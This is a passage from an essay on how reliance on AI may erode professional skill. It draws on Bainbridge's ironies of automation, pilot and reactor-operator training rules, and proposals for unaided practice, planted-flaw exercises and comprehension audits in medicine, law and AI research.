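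Huntley (2026) proposes in *software doesn't need to be readable anymore. it needs to be explainable* that people read an explanation of a program instead of its code. This would work fairly well for the late fee. If the AI reports that the program charges a one-time fee of 5% of the pre-tax price, the shop owner can see whether that is right, and can enter an old invoice to check that the program does what the explanation describes. Reading an explanation would work less well for the plagiarism detector, because the mistake was in the explanation.

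AI-assisted programming still has plenty of specialists, because nearly everyone with a few years' experience learned to code by hand. As they retire, that will change slowly and without anyone noticing. The code may also become harder to read. Nir Shavit, a computer scientist at MIT, predicts in MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (2026) that AI will abandon human habits of writing code, much as chess programs stopped playing like people. In that case, knowing how to program by hand would not be enough to repair what the AI had written.

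### Which work qualifies

| Task given to AI | Can people state it exactly? | Do mistakes show? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a program to a new language | Yes, the old program defines the right answers | Yes, if people compare the two |
| Putting legal citations in the required style | Yes, in published rules | Yes, on the page |
| Writing a program from ordinary instructions | Only in part | Those that somebody tests for |
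| Finding every case that bears on a dispute | No | Often not until the other side finds one |
| Looking for growths in the bowel | Only in part | Sometimes not for years |

The top two tasks come closest to meeting the conditions. A junior lawyer loses very little by never having formatted a citation by hand but may lose a great deal by never having searched for cases, although both tasks are part of writing the same brief. The conditions therefore apply to tasks rather than whole professions, and few professional jobs consist only of tasks that people can state exactly.

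Writing software falls between the two. Knowledge of the problem already matters more than a background in coding, which suggests that for much ordinary software people may be able to stop typing the code, and perhaps stop reading some of it. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) writes that he once advised developers to review every line that AI wrote. He now thinks every change needs some review and a person who takes responsibility for it, but that person doesn't always have to read it all.

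Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, is stricter, but still exempts prototypes and programs that people write for their own use. Neither meets the four conditions. The missing skill is harmless in these cases because mistakes do little damage, and anyone who notices the program behaving oddly can throw it away. But if a clinic's doctors had never learned to find growths without software, and the software overlooked one kind, the clinic might find out only when patients came back with cancer.

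## Can training replace the practice that automation removed?

Few professional tasks meet all four conditions, so people who never did the work by hand will often still need part of the skill. They will have it if something else supplies the practice that the automated job no longer gives. Reactor operators and airline pilots get substitute practice because the law requires it. People who work with generative AI usually get it only if they, their employer or a school arranges it.

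### Bainbridge's remedies

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Where this was plainly unrealistic, the plant had to provide simulators instead. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behavior of a process. Simple pictures of a control panel can teach operators to recognize some faults, provided that the faults show in steady readings and the operator has time to let the readings settle. Faults that show as changes over time require a simulator whose readings also change, and operators can learn fast, accurate reactions only on a simulator that closely copies the real plant.

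Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, and even when engineers can predict a fault, they may not know how the plant would behave. Bainbridge therefore wanted operators to learn general strategies rather than set responses. A trainer might choose a rare fault that the trainee has never heard of and has to work out from the instruments. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions did not cover a problem.

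Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the most training. A company may therefore have to spend the most on training when its own record gives it the least reason to.

### Reactor operators

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island showed that simulator training is limited by the faults the simulator can reproduce. A valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing cooling water, but the operators cut back the emergency supply because one instrument's reading led them to think there was plenty. The presidential commission that investigated found that the operators' training simulator could not show the water level rising while pressure fell, the combination that had confused them.

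The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American reactors, later tightened its training rules. Licensed operators now take an operating test every year, usually on a full-scope simulator that copies their own control room, and a written examination at least every two years. To keep an active licence, they must also work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning to the post. These shifts keep operators familiar with the plant, but the reactor is steady most of the time, so they practise for emergencies on the simulator.

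The industry's later safety record can't show how much the simulators helped, because plants also improved their instruments and rewrote their emergency procedures. Simulator training doesn't guarantee much by itself. The pipeline operators in Edmonton had trained on simulators, but the sessions had become routine, and the operators misread their alarms for 17 hours.

### Hand-flying, by rule and by advice

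Airline regulators have adopted both of Bainbridge's remedies. They require simulator training, but for the most part they only advise airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent airlines a one-page alert, *Manual Flight Operations*. FAA analysts had found an increase in manual handling errors, and the agency encouraged airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand when their workload was low.

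That November the FAA issued a binding rule, *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013), prompted in part by the 2009 crash of a regional airliner near Buffalo, New York. Airlines must train pilots in manual handling and in recovering from stalls and upsets, which are unintended departures from normal flight. AVweb's *FAA Issues Final Pilot Training Rule* reports that the FAA estimated the cost at up to $354 million and the benefits at $689 million, and gave airlines five years to comply. The FAA made these estimates before any airline had trained a pilot under the rule. If the training delivers less than about half the expected benefit, it will cost more than it saves.

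By 2017 the compulsory exercises included flying with unreliable airspeed readings and flying an instrument departure and arrival by hand, according to the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017). Neither co-pilot of Air France 447 had trained for hand-flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude.

It was harder to find out whether any of this changed what pilots did. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) is an audit of the FAA's work by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which reported the FAA's estimate that airlines used automation for 90% of flight time. The auditors found that the FAA could not tell how often pilots flew by hand and had no adequate way to assess how well they did it, according to Aviation Today's *FAA to Consider New Airline Pilot Training Requirements* (2016). PBS's *Government not ensuring airline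 pilots' skills are sharp* adds that the FAA had not checked whether airlines were following its 2013 advice.

The FAA's fullest guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), has no legal force. It recommends that pilots occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and perhaps an entire flight. It also asks airlines to plan how pilots will regain their skills after an absence. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. Studies of pilots' skill suggest that recent practice helps, but they don't show how much is enough.

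The FAA also warns that pilots know many of the required exercises so well that the results may not reveal their underlying skill. It suggests less familiar tests, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without a flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control. In a 2013 experiment, Casner and two colleagues tested this concern by giving 18 airline pilots three emergencies that airlines rehearse regularly. The pilots responded well and in similar ways when the emergencies came in the usual way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. They had less practice in recognising when to use the procedures than in carrying them out.

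Another FAA document cites Casner's navigation study as showing that thinking skills, such as navigating and recognising failures, erode quickly without practice, but the study did not measure a decline.

European policy is more cautious about hand-flying with passengers aboard. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommends that pilots practise this way when feasible, after a careful assessment of the conditions. Some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible. EASA also wants airlines to monitor their flight data for deviations caused by hand-flying. This is a sensible way to detect harm, but fear of such monitoring already discourages pilots from practising.

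A survey of 23 airlines, reported in Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), suggests that the advice has had an uneven effect. About 30% of the airlines said they knew little about their pilots' manual proficiency. Respondents said that many airlines discourage or ban hand-flying on passenger flights, and that less experienced pilots practise it less than senior pilots. Sunjoo Advani, whose company ran the survey, also described data from an airline outside Europe, where 25% to 30% of pilots used the rudder heavily after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. Without earlier data from that airline, it is unclear whether its training had helped, failed or never addressed the problem.

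### Refreshing a skill and learning it

Simulator training for working pilots may become cheaper. EASA has introduced an optional method that lets airlines and schools choose a device to suit each training task, and *ED Decision 2026/006/R* (2026) covers its use in airlines' recurrent training. According to AFM's *EASA introduces capability based FSTD qualification framework in 2026*, this may allow more training on simpler devices for tasks that don't need every feature of a full simulator. Bainbridge had also distinguished these tasks from ones that do.

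Scott Sykes, an executive at a large American flying school, says in *The Cockpit Is the Worst Classroom We Have* that the simulators in early flight training are so basic that students do much of their repetitive practice in the aircraft. Even the best students at his school need 40 to 45 hours in an aircraft for a private licence, although the legal minimum is 30. The school is developing better simulators for the repetitive work and will keep the aircraft for learning how flight feels. It has not yet shown how many hours this will save.

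Refreshing a skill takes much less time than learning it. The European Union requires airline pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years, or 16 hours a year. The multi-crew licence requires at least 240 hours of training, equivalent to 15 years of refreshers. The refresher rules are therefore a better model for maintaining skills than for teaching them to people who never had them, because every airline pilot has already had the first 240 hours.

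People have proposed several ways to supply both kinds of practice in professions that use AI. A few schools and firms have adopted some of them, but none of the proposals below includes a measurement of how much skill people gained or kept.

### Competence first, then AI

Ke and colleagues, who helped define never-skilling, propose three phases of medical training. According to The Next Web, trainees would first build competence without AI, then learn how sceptical to be of it, and only then use it under supervision.

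Quinn adapts the scheme to dentistry. In the first phase, students may use AI to study, but they interpret X-rays, make diagnoses and plan treatments themselves. Examiners test them with the AI switched off and ask them to explain their reasoning. Quinn blames schools rather than students for never-skilling, because a school that lets students advance on work they can do only with AI may produce graduates without the skill. Quinn also cites a review of teaching with software that detects tooth decay, which found that students sometimes spotted more decay with the software, but found little evidence that the learning lasted.

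The order of the phases makes sense if people need knowledge to judge AI output, but trials of AI assistants so far have not tested it. Most varied whether learners had AI, or what kind, rather than when in their training they received it. Another proposal, DEFT-AI, is a scheme for teachers supervising trainees who already use AI. It comes from a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, summarised in Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees*.

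*Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (Pisan, 2026) describes computer science courses at the University of Washington Bothell in which Pisan gives students access to AI in stages. Pisan bars AI from introductory programming, where students write their first loops by hand. In the next course, students may use it on projects but take exams with pen and paper. In the course on AI, they have to use it. Pisan makes no claim about how much the students learned.

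Two practical difficulties arose in the AI course, which had 46 students in spring 2026. Pisan had abolished exams, but when groups of students designed their own fair assessment, most brought exams back. Pisan had also planned for students to build a language model from scratch, so that they would understand the tool they used, but this became optional reading when class time ran short. If a profession relies on extra lessons to replace lost practice, busy teachers may drop those lessons first.

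### Unaided practice on real patients

Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), whose team includes a member of Lufthansa's flight safety department, want doctors to borrow from aviation. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests minimum amounts of unaided practice, quotas of cases without AI, unannounced breaks from AI and simulations in which the AI fails. Doctors' results on the unaided cases would show whether their skills were slipping. The team notes that hospitals rarely measure doctors' diagnostic accuracy after their final examinations, though Britain regularly measures the accuracy of staff who screen photographs for diabetic eye disease.

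Ong and colleagues recommend a quota, but the FAA tells airlines to avoid quotas until there is better evidence. The paper's claim that skill loss from automation is predictable and reversible also goes further than the studies of pilots support, since most of them compared different pilots at a single point in time.

Unaided practice can also harm patients if the AI is good. Suppose a doctor does 200 colonoscopies a year and finds an adenoma in 30% of them with AI and 25% without. Requiring the doctor to do 20 of them unaided would mean missing adenomas in one more patient each year. Suppose the practice also stops the doctor's unaided rate from falling to 20%. If the software is down for two examinations a year, the doctor would find adenomas in only one more patient every ten years as a result.

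If its only benefit is protection against outages, the quota causes ten times as many missed findings as it prevents. But the practice may also make the doctor better at noticing what the software misses. If it raised the detection rate in the remaining 178 examinations by about half a percentage point, the quota would prevent as many missed findings as it causes. These figures are invented, but they show that the case for a quota depends mostly on whether unaided practice improves supervision, which nobody has measured.

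For still images, doctors can avoid the trade-off by reading the image first and switching on the AI's marks afterwards. The patient then gets both readings, but the doctor spends more time, so a hospital that expects AI to save time may resist this approach. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

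Bainbridge also warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Switching the AI off openly avoids this problem, and faked errors are safer in a simulator than on a ward.

### Drafts with planted mistakes

SLW, an American patent law firm, has built a simulator for junior lawyers. In *How AI Changes the Apprenticeship Path*, the firm explains that juniors used to develop good judgment through a few hundred rounds of drafting patent claims, having a partner criticize them heavily and drafting them again. AI now does much of that drafting, so the firm's software gives juniors practice cases in which they draft claims, respond to objections from patent examiners and rehearse conversations with clients. In a separate module, they look for deliberate flaws in AI-generated work, using the source documents.

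*Looks Fine to Me* gives some reason to expect the exercise to work, because programmers in the study fixed more hidden defects after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. But a trainee told to look for flaws will probably search harder than a lawyer who has just read forty sound drafts. The firm can also plant only mistakes that somebody there already knows about, much as a simulator can reproduce only known faults. Mixing in sound drafts would show whether trainees also "correct" things that are right.

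SLW describes the software partly to attract recruits and publishes no results or costs. If a few hundred rounds means 300, and each takes five hours, a junior would need 1,500 hours, most of a working year. Checking exercises are shorter, but the firm also has its juniors practise drafting.

### Examining people on AI's work

An employer can also test whether people understand the particular work they have approved. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose this for companies that build advanced AI in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They report that AI already writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An independent auditor would choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, like examiners at a thesis defence. The researchers could use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer. For every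 important aspect, at least one of them would have to show adequate understanding. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they had corrected the failure.

Auditors do not need to examine everything. If people fail to understand a quarter of the work, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. If they fail to understand only 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. These figures assume that failures are independent and that an auditor always recognises one.

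The audits would give people a reason to learn but would not teach them. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. The auditors would also need expert knowledge of the research, because they must ask questions and judge the answers from their own understanding. If a whole generation of researchers fails to learn the work, qualified auditors will become scarce too.

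Bodkin and colleagues compare their audits to the licensing exams for reactor operators. They concede that those exams cover engineered systems whose principles are well understood, while nobody can yet fully explain how advanced AI models behave, so their auditors would not expect researchers to explain a model's inner workings.

### Why knowledge work is harder

Knowledge workers need little equipment to practise, and nothing like a flight simulator. A lawyer who drafts a brief from last year's case file without AI is doing almost exactly the real task, and so is a programmer who fixes an old bug without it.

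The difficulty is giving trainees feedback. A flight simulator calculates what the aircraft would have done, and a programmer can at least run the tests, but a practice legal brief teaches little until someone experienced reads it. AI could comment on the brief, though a novice could not easily tell when the comments were wrong. *Redesigning residency training with artificial intelligence*, which sets out an untested framework for training doctors and physicists who treat cancer, predicts that AI will improve teaching more than it reduces teachers' workload.

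Practice cases also lack real consequences. A junior whose practice brief misses a precedent doesn't have to explain the omission to a judge or a client. Advani calls even airline simulators forgiving, because they leave out much of the fatigue, traffic and surprise of real flights.

No general rule requires lawyers or programmers to maintain their unaided skills. Many American states require lawyers to attend continuing-education classes, but not to draft without AI. Practice therefore depends on employers choosing to pay for it, and AI makes it more expensive. In the hypothetical law firm that loses its AI, a junior who has never learned to draft needs ten hours to write a brief by hand and one hour to check a brief written by AI. In an eight-hour day, the junior could check eight AI-written briefs but would not finish one by hand.

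The firm may also train someone who then leaves. Suppose practice costs a firm €20,000 a year in lost work per junior for three years, and the skill is worth €15,000 a year for the next ten years to whoever employs that person.

| Juniors who leave each year | Firm's expected cost for each junior | Firm's expected return |
|---|---|---|
| None | €60,000 | €150,000 |
| 10% | €54,000 | €71,000 |
| 25% | €46,000 | €24,000 |

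The training is worth far more than it costs, but once more than about 15% of juniors leave each year, the firm paying for it loses money. It may lose money even if they stay, because a skilled lawyer can ask for higher pay. The economist Gary Becker argued in the 1960s that firms in competitive markets would not pay to teach skills equally useful elsewhere, so workers would have to pay through lower wages while they learned. Juniors might accept lower wages, but only if they can tell which firms actually teach. SLW's pitch to recruits suggests that at least one firm hopes to gain from being known for teaching.

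Airlines also lose pilots they have trained, but the American requirement for stall and upset training applies to every airline, so none can save money by skipping it. A medical board or bar association could also require unaided practice from every doctor or lawyer, if it knew how much to require. The FAA has studied pilots for decades and still declines to set a number of hours for hand-flying.
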